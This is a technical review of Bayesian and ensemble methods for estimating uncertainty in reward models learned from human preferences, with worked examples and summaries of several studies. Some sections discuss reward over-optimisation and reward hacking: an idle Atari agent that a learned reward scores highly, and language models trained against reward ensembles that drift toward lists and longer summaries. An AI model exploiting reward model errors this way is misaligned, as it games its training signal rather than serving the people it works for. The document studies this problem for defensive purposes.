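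Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, which can differ between chains, so, as with ensembles, only reward gaps can be compared across chains. Reward models also tend to start from one pretrained language model, while the image classifiers started from independent random weights. Chains that start from the same weights may all end up near the same solution, which would remove much of the diversity the recipe depends on. Sampling only the last layer of a reward model, which the next section covers, takes less compute but gives up that diversity from the start.

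## The case for treating only some of the weights as uncertain

Most researchers who want a posterior over a reward model apply Bayes' rule to only a small part of the network's weights and fix the others at their trained values. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) describes the simplest version as Bayesian linear or logistic regression on features that a network has learned.

This approach reflects the view that the uncertainty is mainly about what people value in an answer. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text to represent an answer's length, tone and subject, and perhaps its accuracy. The comparisons are few, and they are needed mainly to determine which of these things people value. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) add in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that Bayesian methods have more to offer in fine-tuning than in pretraining,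 because fine-tuning uses far less data and tends to make models overconfident. A posterior over only some of the weights is also convenient because a Gaussian often fits it well. In the simplest version, one pass through the network gives both a reward and its uncertainty, while sampling the network may take hundreds of passes.

### A Gaussian over the last layer

Let z be the list of numbers that the last hidden layer outputs for a question and its answer. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = θᵀz, and only θ is uncertain. Comparison i then matters only through d_i = z_i⁺ − z_i⁻, the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

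L(θ) = Σ_i −log σ(θᵀd_i) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Its slope is λθ − Σ_i σ(−θᵀd_i) d_i, which is zero at the MAP estimate. Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

H = Σ_i w_i d_i d_iᵀ + λI, with w_i = σ(θᵀd_i) σ(−θᵀd_i)

Each comparison adds to H the outer product of its feature difference with itself, multiplied by w_i. This factor is 0.25 when the model gives the two answers equal rewards and 0.018 when the rewards differ by 4, because an easily predicted choice provides little information. The Laplace approximation to the posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ_MAP and covariance H⁻¹. The reward of an answer therefore has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is the uncertainty estimate in *RewardUQ*, and the gap between two answers has standard deviation √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

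In the earlier example of length and accuracy, the answers in all 100 comparisons differ by one unit of each feature, and the prior variance of 2 makes λ equal to 0.5. At the MAP estimate both weights are 0.97 and each comparison has w = 0.109, so

H = [11.44, 10.94; 10.94, 11.44] and H⁻¹ = [1.022, −0.978; −0.978, 1.022]

The semicolons separate the rows. As before, the gap's standard deviation is about 0.3 for a pair like those in the data, d = (1, 1), and 2 for a padded answer, d = (1, −1). The table shows the effect of ten more comparisons of either kind.

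| Comparisons | Weights (length, accuracy) | Uncertainty for d = (1, 1) | Uncertainty for d = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 | (0.97, 0.97) | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Plus 10 of the same kind, 9 won by the better answer | (0.98, 0.98) | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| Plus 10 with a padded answer, 9 won by the accurate one | (0.08, 1.86) | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Applying the formula for a single answer's uncertainty to each of two answers separately can overstate the uncertainty in comparing them. Suppose two answers have features (3, 2) and (2, 1). Their rewards have standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.10, but the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.30, because most of the uncertainty is shared and cancels. *RewardUQ* calculates its bounds on a preference from the two separate uncertainties. With bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean, this puts the probability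 that people prefer the first answer between 0.40 and 0.99. Using the standard deviation of the difference instead gives a range of 0.84 to 0.90.

*RewardUQ* also follows earlier work in leaving out the factors w_i, so H does not depend on θ and new comparisons can be added to it directly. But w_i is never above 0.25, so leaving it out overstates the information in each comparison. In the example, this lowers the uncertainty for d = (1, 1) from 0.30 to 0.10 but leaves the uncertainty for d = (1, −1) at 2, so multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant cannot correct both.

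The predicted probability of a choice is the average of σ over the Gaussian for the gap. If the gap has mean m and variance v, this average is close to σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)). After the ten comparisons with padded answers, a single network with the MAP weights gives the next padded answer a 14% chance of winning, while the average gives it 17%. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) describes a factor like √(1 + πv/8) as a temperature that varies from input to input.

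The correction matters more for extreme answers. If d becomes ten times as long, the single network is practically certain of the outcome. But the standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the averaged probability that the accurate answer wins levels off at about 97%. This fits a 2020 finding by Kristiadi and colleagues that even a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer makes ReLU networks measurably less overconfident. Gillis and Trappenberg cite that finding in favour of the method.

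Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give three reasons for treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Computing a Hessian takes a full pass over a dataset that keeps growing as people answer questions. The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. For a whole network, the Hessian may also fail to be positive definite, in which case it does not define a Gaussian. Their reward model has about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model, so the exact Hessian has some 262,000 entries and takes up about a megabyte.

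They compared a small network of this type with a Gaussian process on the artificial problem of finding the lowest point of a long curved valley (the Rosenbrock function) from pairwise comparisons alone. In two dimensions, the Gaussian process processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours, and the network's final error was 44% lower. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network used all 4,000. This supports using a network in place of a Gaussian process, but it doesn't test the last-layer posterior against other ways of representing uncertainty in a network.

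### Sampling the last layer

An earlier method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, also uses frozen features but does not use the Gaussian. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Atari games, learning rewards from 12 ranked recordings of play, which give 66 pairwise comparisons. A network reduces each screen to 64 features, and Markov chain Monte Carlo samples the 64 weights that turn the features into a reward.

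The method is fast because the reward of a whole game is θᵀΦ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its screens. A program computes Φ once per game, so testing a new θ takes only 64 multiplications per game. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods had to train a game-playing agent for each candidate reward, which Brown and colleagues estimated would take more than ten hours per sample.

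Samples of θ can be used to estimate how badly an agent might be doing. Brown and colleagues computed the mean and the 5th percentile of the predicted total reward for several agents in the game Beam Rider. One agent did nothing, which kept the game running for 99,994 steps until the emulator timed out.

| Agent | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained agent tested | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
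| Agent that does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

A single averaged reward function would have ranked the idle agent first, but the 5th percentile shows how uncertain that high average is. Much of the uncertainty comes from the length of the idle agent's game. The distance from the mean to the 5th percentile is 64 times as large for the idle agent, but its game is 34 times as long, so the uncertainty per step is only about twice as large.

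In Breakout, the lower bound was higher for the worse agent. An agent trained on the MAP reward scored 401, far above the best recorded game's 32, but its 5th percentile was −370. An agent that never released the ball scored 0 and had a 5th percentile of 1. The recorded games had never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the posterior still gave some probability to hitting them being bad. Adding one game by each agent to the ranking corrected the 5th percentiles to 289 and −13.5. The uncertainty thus reflected gaps in the data but did not reliably show which agent was cheating.

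### Low-rank adapters

A posterior over only the last layer treats the weights in all earlier layers as certain. Low-rank adapters allow some uncertainty in those layers with a moderate amount of extra computation. Fine-tuning with adapters keeps each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, UV. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Yang and colleagues trained about 6 million adapter weights in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the ordinary way, then applied a Laplace approximation to all of them.

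The full Hessian of 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries, so the method simplifies it by treating each thin matrix as a separate layer and ignoring correlations between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature with a Kronecker factorisation, which combines two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. One of these can still be 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the matrix that the adapter was meant to avoid training, so the method compresses it.

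The next step is to linearise the network. Near the MAP estimate, the reward of an answer x is approximately

r(x) ≈ r_MAP(x) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_MAP)

where g(x) is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. If the weights have covariance Σ, the reward has variance g(x)ᵀΣg(x). This is the last-layer formula with the gradient in place of the features.

Linearising looks like one approximation too many, since one could draw weights from the Gaussian and run the real network with them. But Yang and colleagues note that researchers commonly find linearised predictions better, and the two-weight network u(x) = abx suggests why. Ten people had all chosen the larger option, and the exact posterior gave a probability of about 0.87 that the next would too. At the peak a = b = 1.48, the linearised model gives the utility gap a mean of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 0.94, which also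 leads to 0.87. Drawing a and b from the same Gaussian and multiplying them lowers the mean gap to 1.80 and the probability to 0.81. The weights that fit the data lie along a curve, and the Gaussian's straight axis leads away from it. (These figures use the Fisher information for the curvature, as Yang and colleagues do. Ignoring the correlation between a and b, as their layer-by-layer version would, raises the linearised standard deviation to 1.21.)

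Yang and colleagues set the prior variance by maximising the Laplace estimate of the evidence, which needs no separate validation data. This step is the doubtful part of the method, because flat directions in an adapter can make the estimate very inaccurate even when the predictions are good.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the method to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They subtracted a multiple of each reward's standard deviation or variance from the reward, and tested this when picking the best of many sampled answers. The penalty applies to each answer separately, so it includes uncertainty that two answers to the same question share.

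The Laplace version did less well in later tests of adapter posteriors on other tasks. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared about eight ways of fine-tuning Qwen3 models on question answering, with text and images. The Laplace method gave inconsistent results across datasets and used far more memory than the others as models grew. It was also slower than a single network, although it runs the network only once per prediction. When the model had to choose its own training examples, ten at a time, the Laplace method did worse than the other Bayesian ones. The researchers suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

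Samplawski and colleagues found that Bayesian adapters improved the predicted probabilities when the training set was small, but on a commonsense-reasoning task the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. When the goal was only good calibration on familiar data, *temperature scaling* was often about as good. It divides every score by one number fitted on validation data. Reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons may therefore gain little from Bayesian adapters on answers like those in the data. The case for a posterior is stronger for choosing what to ask and for recognising unfamiliar answers. On the second point, Samplawski and colleagues found Bayesian adapters less certain than single networks on images they had corrupted with noise.

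### Moving all the weights in a few directions

Another option lets every weight in the network vary, but only along a small number of fixed directions. PreferenceEKF, the method that Zhou and Biyik propose, writes the full set of weights as

θ = Az + θ*

Here z is a list of 200 coordinates (no longer the features of an answer), each column of A is a direction in weight space, and θ* is a starting point. The covariance of z has 40,000 entries. For all the weights of their network, which has two hidden layers of 64 units, it would have tens of millions. The procedure is as follows:

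1. Train the network on eight comparisons for 420 steps, and use the final weights as θ*.
2. Discard the first 20 steps and keep every second setting of the weights from the rest. A singular value decomposition of these 200 snapshots gives the columns of A.
3. Give each coordinate of z a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 0.07.
4. Choose a question, collect the answer, and update the mean and covariance of z. Repeat until the budget of 60 questions runs out.

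The update uses an *extended Kalman filter*, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. It treats an answer y, which is 1 or 0, as a measurement of the predicted probability h(z) with Gaussian noise of variance V. If μ and Σ are the current mean and covariance of z, and g is the gradient of h at μ, then

K = Σg / (gᵀΣg + V)

μ_new = μ + K(y − h(μ))

Σ_new = Σ − K gᵀΣ

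The mean moves in proportion to the prediction error, y − h(μ), and the covariance shrinks in the direction that the question tested. The filter needs only the latest answer for each update, whereas the other methods in the study reprocess all the answers so far. The filter also repeats the linearisation five times per answer and adds 0.0001 to every variance before each update so that the model keeps learning.

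Treating a yes-or-no answer as a Gaussian measurement changes how much the model learns from each answer. In the earlier example of a single weight with an N(0, 1) prior and one person who chose the larger option, the exact posterior has mean 0.41 and variance 0.83. With V = 0.07, the value that Zhou and Biyik use, the filter gives a mean of 0.87 and a variance of 0.62. With V = 0.25, the true variance when both answers are equally likely, it gives 0.39 and 0.81. Setting V to 0.07 therefore makes the model learn faster than it would under Bayes' rule whenever its predicted probability is between about 8% and 92%.

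When the model is confidently wrong, the filter errs in the opposite direction and updates too little. The gradient g contains the factor σ(gap)σ(−gap), which is tiny when the predicted gap is large. Suppose the weight has mean −4 and variance 1, and a person again chooses the larger option. Bayes' rule moves the mean by nearly 1, and the filter moves it by about a third. Ordinary training corrects such mistakes most strongly, whereas the filter will be slow to correct a wrong preference once it has learned one. Zhou and Biyik present the small updates as a sensible response to low uncertainty, and they chose the noise level with mistaken labels in mind. They report that performance is sensitive to all three variances.

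### What PreferenceEKF achieved

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks involving running robots, a pen-twirling robotic hand, and mazes. A program compared 50-step clips using the true reward, and roughly 5% to 15% of its answers were wrong. They scored each learned reward model by the probability it assigned to 3,000 held-out answers, averaged over the course of learning.

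PreferenceEKF clearly beat an ensemble of five networks, dropout, and a Laplace approximation over all the weights. It did slightly better than Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer, but that difference could be chance. Choosing questions by expected information instead of at random did not significantly help PreferenceEKF, though it helped the ensemble considerably.

PreferenceEKF's main advantage was speed. It ran about 5 times faster than the ensemble and over 40 times faster than last-layer sampling, which took 780 minutes compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF. The sampler had to run a new chain after every answer. Someone who collects all the comparisons first, as in the Atari work, needs only one chain and would lose much less time by sampling. The filter's speed matters most when a person is waiting for the next question.

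The ensemble does worse partly because it has few models. In a smaller experiment with five models each, the typical (geometric mean) probability of a correct answer was 0.80 for PreferenceEKF and 0.60 for the ensemble. With 100 models each, it was 0.77 and 0.73. Few people would train 100 networks, but PreferenceEKF can draw 100 weight settings from its Gaussian with almost no extra computation.

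The better fit did not produce better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained control policies on the learned rewards, and the policies performed similarly whichever method had supplied the reward. They matched or fell slightly below policies trained on the true reward. The test was undemanding because the training algorithm used a fixed set of recorded movements. Such algorithms tend to stay close to their data, so the policies had little chance to exploit outcomes that a reward model overrated. The experiment leaves open whether the posterior would protect against such errors under stronger optimisation.

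It is also unclear whether the method would work for large language models, as Zhou and Biyik acknowledge. For tasks with images, they had to keep the weights of an image network fixed and apply the subspace only to the small network on top. On those tasks, PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble.

### Doubt about what the features leave out

The three mechanisms differ in how fully they provide the benefits supporters promise. Only the Gaussian over the last layer gives an uncertainty estimate from a single forward pass. The adapter method also needs a gradient for each answer, and PreferenceEKF runs the network once for every sampled setting of the weights. But the main objection to partial posteriors is strongest when they cover only the last layer.

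If the frozen network gives the same features to an answer with a real citation and one with an invented citation, then d = 0, so the predicted gap and its uncertainty √(dᵀH⁻¹d) are both exactly 0. The model therefore predicts with complete certainty that people do not care whether citations are real, and no number of comparisons will change that prediction. If the features capture only part of the difference, the model will underestimate the uncertainty to a corresponding degree.

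*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls the general problem *feature collapse*. An unconstrained network can map unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as its training data, and so give them the same high confidence. The paper argues that training the features for a Gaussian process on top encourages this. Brown and colleagues similarly worried that features trained on comparisons alone might fit the few comparisons available but miss what matters for the true reward. They therefore also trained their network to predict the player's actions, the next screen and the time between two screens, and to reconstruct the current screen. Both kinds of training together worked better than either alone.

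A subspace can miss uncertainty in the same way. If the eight warm-up comparisons in the length-and-accuracy example all had d = (1, 1), every training step would change both weights equally, so the snapshots would differ only in that direction. The subspace would then give w₁ − w₂ an uncertainty of 0, whereas the full posterior gives 2. Random directions avoid this dependence on the first few comparisons. Zhou and Biyik found that they matched or outperformed the snapshots once the subspace was large enough, and that a version with random directions and no warm-up data still outperformed the other methods. Restricting uncertainty to a subspace seems to do little harm, at least in small control networks.

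For language models, the usual answer is to start from better features. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen network depend heavily on a starting model already tuned for reward modelling. Using such a model is sound practical advice, but it hides part of the problem. The features then reflect millions of earlier comparisons, and the posterior includes no uncertainty about what the network learned to ignore from them.

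Experiments can partly show how much is lost by treating the features as certain. Gillis and Trappenberg describe experiments by Brosse and colleagues in which dropout on the last layer alone clearly improved on a single network, but recovered only part of the benefit of an ensemble or of dropout throughout the network. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a last-layer model can express uncertainty only about boundaries that are linear in its features, and describes its uncertainty estimates as unreliable where data are sparse.

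### Two accounts of what people want

Critics also object that a Gaussian has only one peak. This objection is weaker when only the last layer is uncertain, because the posterior over a linear layer has a single peak anyway. In the example, the Gaussian is also wide enough to include both the view that people care only about length and the view that they care only about accuracy. It gives a lot of probability to mixtures of the two, which seems reasonable.

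Once deeper weights can vary, the two views may be separate peaks. If the padded answer is better by 2 on one peak and worse by 2 on the other, and the peaks are equally probable, the right prediction for the next comparison is 50%. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 gives the same prediction, and it isn't far off on how often two people would agree, giving about 70% when the true figure is 79%. But the Laplace approximation stays around whichever peak training reached, so it predicts close to 88% or close to 12%, and this error comes more from where the approximation is centred than from its Gaussian shape.

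A better posterior would not solve the problem of disagreement between people. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the program's answers with labels from crowds of people, no method predicted them well, and active question selection improved none of them. They suggest that the crowd's preferences have several peaks and that PreferenceEKF's single Gaussian suits only a single annotator. But the ensemble and the last-layer sampler also failed, and they do not assume a Gaussian. All five methods assumed that everyone shares one utility function. Where people want different things, more data therefore only make the posterior more certain of a compromise.

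When one person's preferences have rival peaks, the obvious remedy is to train several networks and put a small Gaussian around each. Yang and colleagues do this with their adapter-based reward models, but they combine the results in a way that discards the disagreement between networks, which is the most useful part. They average the n rewards and, assuming independence, divide the sum of the n variances by n². If two networks give an answer rewards of +2 and −2, each with a variance of 0.1, the combined reward is 0 with a variance of 0.05, which is lower than either network's variance even though the two disagree. Treating the two as equally likely alternatives would give a variance of 4.1, nearly all of it from the disagreement.

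## The case for ensembles without a weight prior

Many people who build reward models train a few networks separately, average their rewards, and treat the spread as uncertainty. They don't choose a prior over the weights or approximate a posterior, for example by fitting a Gaussian around each network. *RewardUQ* describes such ensembles as the predominant approach to uncertainty in RLHF. Their supporters argue mostly from results. The networks' disagreement is often at least as useful as the uncertainty estimates from more elaborate Bayesian methods, and ordinary training software is enough to produce it.

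### Where the disagreement comes from

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times on the same comparisons, using a different random seed each time. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. Another option is *bootstrapping*, which trains each network on its own dataset, drawn from the original with replacement, so that some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all.

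The example of length and accuracy shows that these two methods supply different kinds of uncertainty. In that example, 100 comparisons determined w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂. Suppose each initial weight comes from a Gaussian with variance 2, the same as the earlier prior.

| What varies between networks | Spread of w₁ + w₂ | Spread of w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0 | 2 |
| Resampled data | 0.3 | 0 |
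| Both | 0.3 | 2 |
| Both, with weight decay | 0.3 | 0 |
| (Exact posterior) | 0.3 | 2 |

Random starts preserve the uncertainty about questions the data don't cover, and resampling adds the uncertainty from having only 100 answers. Ordinary weight decay removes the uncertainty preserved by random starts, because it pulls every network to the same solution.

In a deep network, random starts can also lead to different peaks of the posterior, whereas a single Gaussian stays around one. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this for the strong uncertainty estimates of full ensembles. A small ensemble can miss a peak by chance, though. If half of all training runs end in models that rely on length and half in models that rely on accuracy, three networks will all rely on the same feature a quarter of the time, and five networks will do so one time in sixteen.

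Ensembles of language reward models start out less diverse because the networks usually share a pretrained starting point. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained three 8-billion-parameter models that differed in their seeds, the initial weights of their final layers and their batches of data. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between any two models' rewards. To save compute, other ensembles share most of the network and train only separate low-rank adapters or final layers, called heads. When linear heads are trained with weight decay on a frozen shared network, the loss has a single minimum, so fully trained heads will be identical whatever their random starts.

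### An ensemble that cannot prefer less of a good thing

The most direct case for ensembles in utility learning comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025). The paper considers engineering designs with several qualities measured by a slow simulation, such as a car's weight and crash safety. Its program alternates between testing a new design and asking a decision maker which of two tested results is better.

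Their argument against a Bayesian neural network is that comparisons answered without noise constrain the ratios between weights, since doubling every utility changes no answer, while an independent prior treats each weight separately. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to learn the utility x₁ + 2x₂. After 20 comparisons the average weights had the right ratio, but the correlation between the sampled weights, which would be 1 if the ratio were certain, was only 0.75. It reached about 0.95 after 100 comparisons. A small network with standard normal priors fitted a wavy function of one variable poorly after 100 comparisons and well after 2,000.

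The poor fit is a serious problem when a person will answer only a few dozen questions. The correlations are weaker evidence, because twenty comparisons leave a range of ratios open and a posterior should include that range. Wang and colleagues also point out that the last-layer weights still looked like draws from the prior after 100 comparisons, but Kobialka and colleagues found the same even when the data determined the network's function.

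Their alternative, MoNNE, trains eight small networks from different random starts on the same comparisons. Each has layers of 100, 10 and 1 units. An exponential transformation makes every weight positive, so an improvement in any quality can never lower the utility. If someone prefers A to B, the loss is

max(0, 1 − α(u(A) − u(B)))

where training also adjusts the positive number α. This *hinge loss* is zero once A is far enough ahead. Each network settles on its own scale, so the program standardizes the outputs before combining them.

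Wang and colleagues compared MoNNE with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian version of the monotonic network fitted by variational inference. The table gives the range over six test problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Average probability given to the correct answer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 82–92% | 0.62–0.67 | 0.3–0.5 s |
| MoNNE | 86–96% | 0.86–0.95 | 3.5–5.6 s |
| Variational network | 84–94% | 0.73–0.91 | 61–124 s |

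The middle column rewards overconfidence, although Wang and colleagues present it as a measure of the quality of the uncertainty. A model that assigned probability 1 to its prediction for every pair would score exactly its accuracy, and MoNNE's score is within 0.01 of its accuracy on all six problems. The column therefore can't show whether MoNNE is less certain about the pairs it is more likely to get wrong.

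The design search results are better evidence. MoNNE generally found better designs than the other methods that had to learn the utility function, except that a linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear. Replacing the eight networks with one made the results worse, and so did removing monotonicity. Even without monotonicity, the ensemble beat the Gaussian process.

MoNNE has no prior over weights, but it makes a strong assumption about people's preferences, namely monotonicity. Priors symmetric around zero do not encode this kind of knowledge. An engineer knows in advance that more crash safety is better. Someone training a chatbot has no similar list of measurable qualities that people always want more of, because people sometimes want a longer answer and sometimes a shorter one.

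### Reward ensembles under optimisation pressure

In early work on language reward models, Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that the networks were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Interest revived a year later, when two groups tested whether ensembles could prevent over-optimisation.

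Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, so that they could measure the true reward at every stage. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on identical data with different seeds, and combined the rewards in three ways:

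- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose each of the five models gives one answer a reward of 1, and their rewards for another answer are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. The second answer has the higher mean, at 1.6, but the first has the higher minimum. The first also scores higher under the third rule with a multiplier of 0.5, which lowers the second answer's score to −3.5.

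When the language model generated as many as 12,500 answers and kept the best, ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Increasing the ensemble from three networks to four helped, but adding a fifth made little difference.

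Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human judgements. They tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuning each into five reward models per task. All 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

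An ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models was consistently better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest models, when summarising Reddit posts, the summaries selected by the separately pretrained ensemble scored higher than the original language model's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. This compares with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single reward model. How the members' scores were combined made little difference, and the mean was usually the best method or close to it.

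### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how training had changed the language models' outputs. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than other answers. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Training against the individual reward models had much the same effects, so disagreement between them did not reveal these problems.

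Their explanation is that the networks disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers but extrapolate in the same way far from the data. This probably also explains part of the difference from the results of Coste and colleagues. Five networks can all learn a slight human preference for longer summaries, but randomly reversed labels give them no common pattern to learn.

Later theory supports the more cautious reading. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against a growing ensemble converges to the policy that the members' average reward favours. This is the policy people want if the members' errors cancel, but any bias they share remains in the policy however many members there are.

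Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the problem. Suppose J reward models have errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them. Then

variance of the averaged error = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1) / J

As the errors become more alike, averaging removes less of them and the disagreement also shrinks. Four reward models in their tests were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1.8. (They measured errors against another learned reward model. Any noise in that yardstick looks like an error common to all four, so the true figure may be higher.)

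No method of analysing the scores can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates lists by 1, the scores look exactly as they would if lists were better by 1. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements. In a small test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab averaged five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a very weak language model. The average picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although the 32 answers included a correct one for 37%. None of the more sophisticated combination rules reliably beat the plain mean, though the full ensemble beat single models by about 3 percentage points.

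### Is an ensemble Bayesian in disguise?

In one simple case, the trained networks in an ensemble are exact samples from the posterior. This happens when utility is linear, people give ratings without noise, and each network's initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian prior. Gradient descent then changes the weights only in directions that the ratings determine and leaves them at their initial values in all other directions.

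With noisy ratings, the procedure also needs a penalty ‖w − w_start‖²/(2τ²) that pulls each network towards its own starting point, and fresh noise added to the ratings each network trains on. In the earlier example, a single weight has an N(0, 1) prior and one rating of 1 with noise of variance 1, so the posterior is N(0.5, 0.5). A network that starts at w₀ and trains on the rating 1 + ε ends at (1 + ε + w₀)/2, which has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, matching the posterior. Without the added noise, the variance would be 0.25.

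Gillis and Trappenberg class ensembles whose networks are pulled toward their starting weights as approximately Bayesian. They call them *anchored ensembles*, a method Pearce and colleagues introduced in 2020. *RewardUQ* uses the same idea for its ensembles of small network heads, adding (λ/d)‖θ − θ_start‖² to each head's loss, where d is the number of weights in the head. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty keeps the heads apart in directions that the comparisons don't determine. It also brings back the weight prior, with a variance of d/(2nλ) because the loss is an average over n comparisons. The Bayesian interpretation requires the starting weights to have the same variance, but standard initialisation rules aren't designed to ensure this.

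An ensemble with no such penalty still depends on something very like a prior, which in practice is the software's rule for initialising the weights. In the table at the start of this section, the spread of 2 in the untested direction comes entirely from the initial weights.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ensembles without relying on a prior. They prove that, as the data grow, the bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty approaches the Bayesian one. The proof assumes that one, and only one, setting of the model's weights represents the truth exactly. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part from resampling the data and a part from random training, and measure both on four classification tasks. Resampling contributed only 11% as much as training randomness on CIFAR-10 images, and 66% as much on a set of 900 photographs of skin lesions.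 An ordinary ensemble, with different seeds and no resampling, closely matched the training part. By these figures, it captured nearly 90% of the total for CIFAR-10 but only about half for the skin lesions. The skin-lesion model was a small network trained on frozen features, which makes it the closest of the four to many reward models.

The measurements are useful, but they don't connect ordinary ensembles to the posterior as firmly as Jain and Bates suggest. If only one setting of the weights is correct, then with enough data every well-trained network should reach essentially the same solution whatever its seed, and the training part should vanish. It was the larger part in all four experiments. The theorem therefore covers a situation quite unlike the one in which they found ensembles to work. (They acknowledge that its assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.)

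In the study by Izmailov and colleagues, an ensemble of 50 networks came about as close to the reference posterior's predictions as a sampler designed to approximate that posterior. It therefore seems reasonable to treat an ensemble as a rough set of posterior samples, where the prior comes from the initialisation and each peak of the posterior is weighted by how often training reaches it.

### What the extra networks cost

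Eight tiny networks that train in four seconds need little computation. For large language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead of ensembles prohibitive when the reward model has to score new answers throughout training. Its method instead trains a single model to predict a range of rewards. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies of a model takes far less computation than pretraining a larger one, and they found that ensembles helped at every model size they tried.

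*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the overhead by giving one shared network three linear heads. In a test with a gold reward model, this countered the over-optimisation seen with a single reward model. But shared features have the same problem as last-layer methods, since the heads' predictions cannot differ over anything the features leave out.

Separate pretraining gives an ensemble the most useful diversity, but it is also the most expensive way to get it. In the summarisation test by Eisenstein and colleagues, separate fine-tuning added 2 percentage points over a single reward model, and separate pretraining added nearly 5. Few organisations would pretrain a large language model five times for the extra 3 points. Five networks also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. If their rewards follow a Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is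 typically off by about a third.

Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data. That may be true of the random variation in a classifier's average prediction, but it is poor advice when the data leave out something people care about. In the length-and-accuracy example, adding a hundred networks would only give a more precise estimate of the spread, which was 2, while adding ten comparisons involving padded answers reduced the spread to 0.82.

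## Whether the prior or the approximation limits these models

Supporters of sampling and supporters of ensembles disagree about how much a better approximation would gain. If the exact posterior makes the best predictions, crude approximations are holding Bayesian networks back, and more accurate ones should help. If the prior is poor, an accurate method only comes closer to the wrong distribution. Much of the evidence comes from a simple manipulation in which researchers raise the posterior to a power:

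p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

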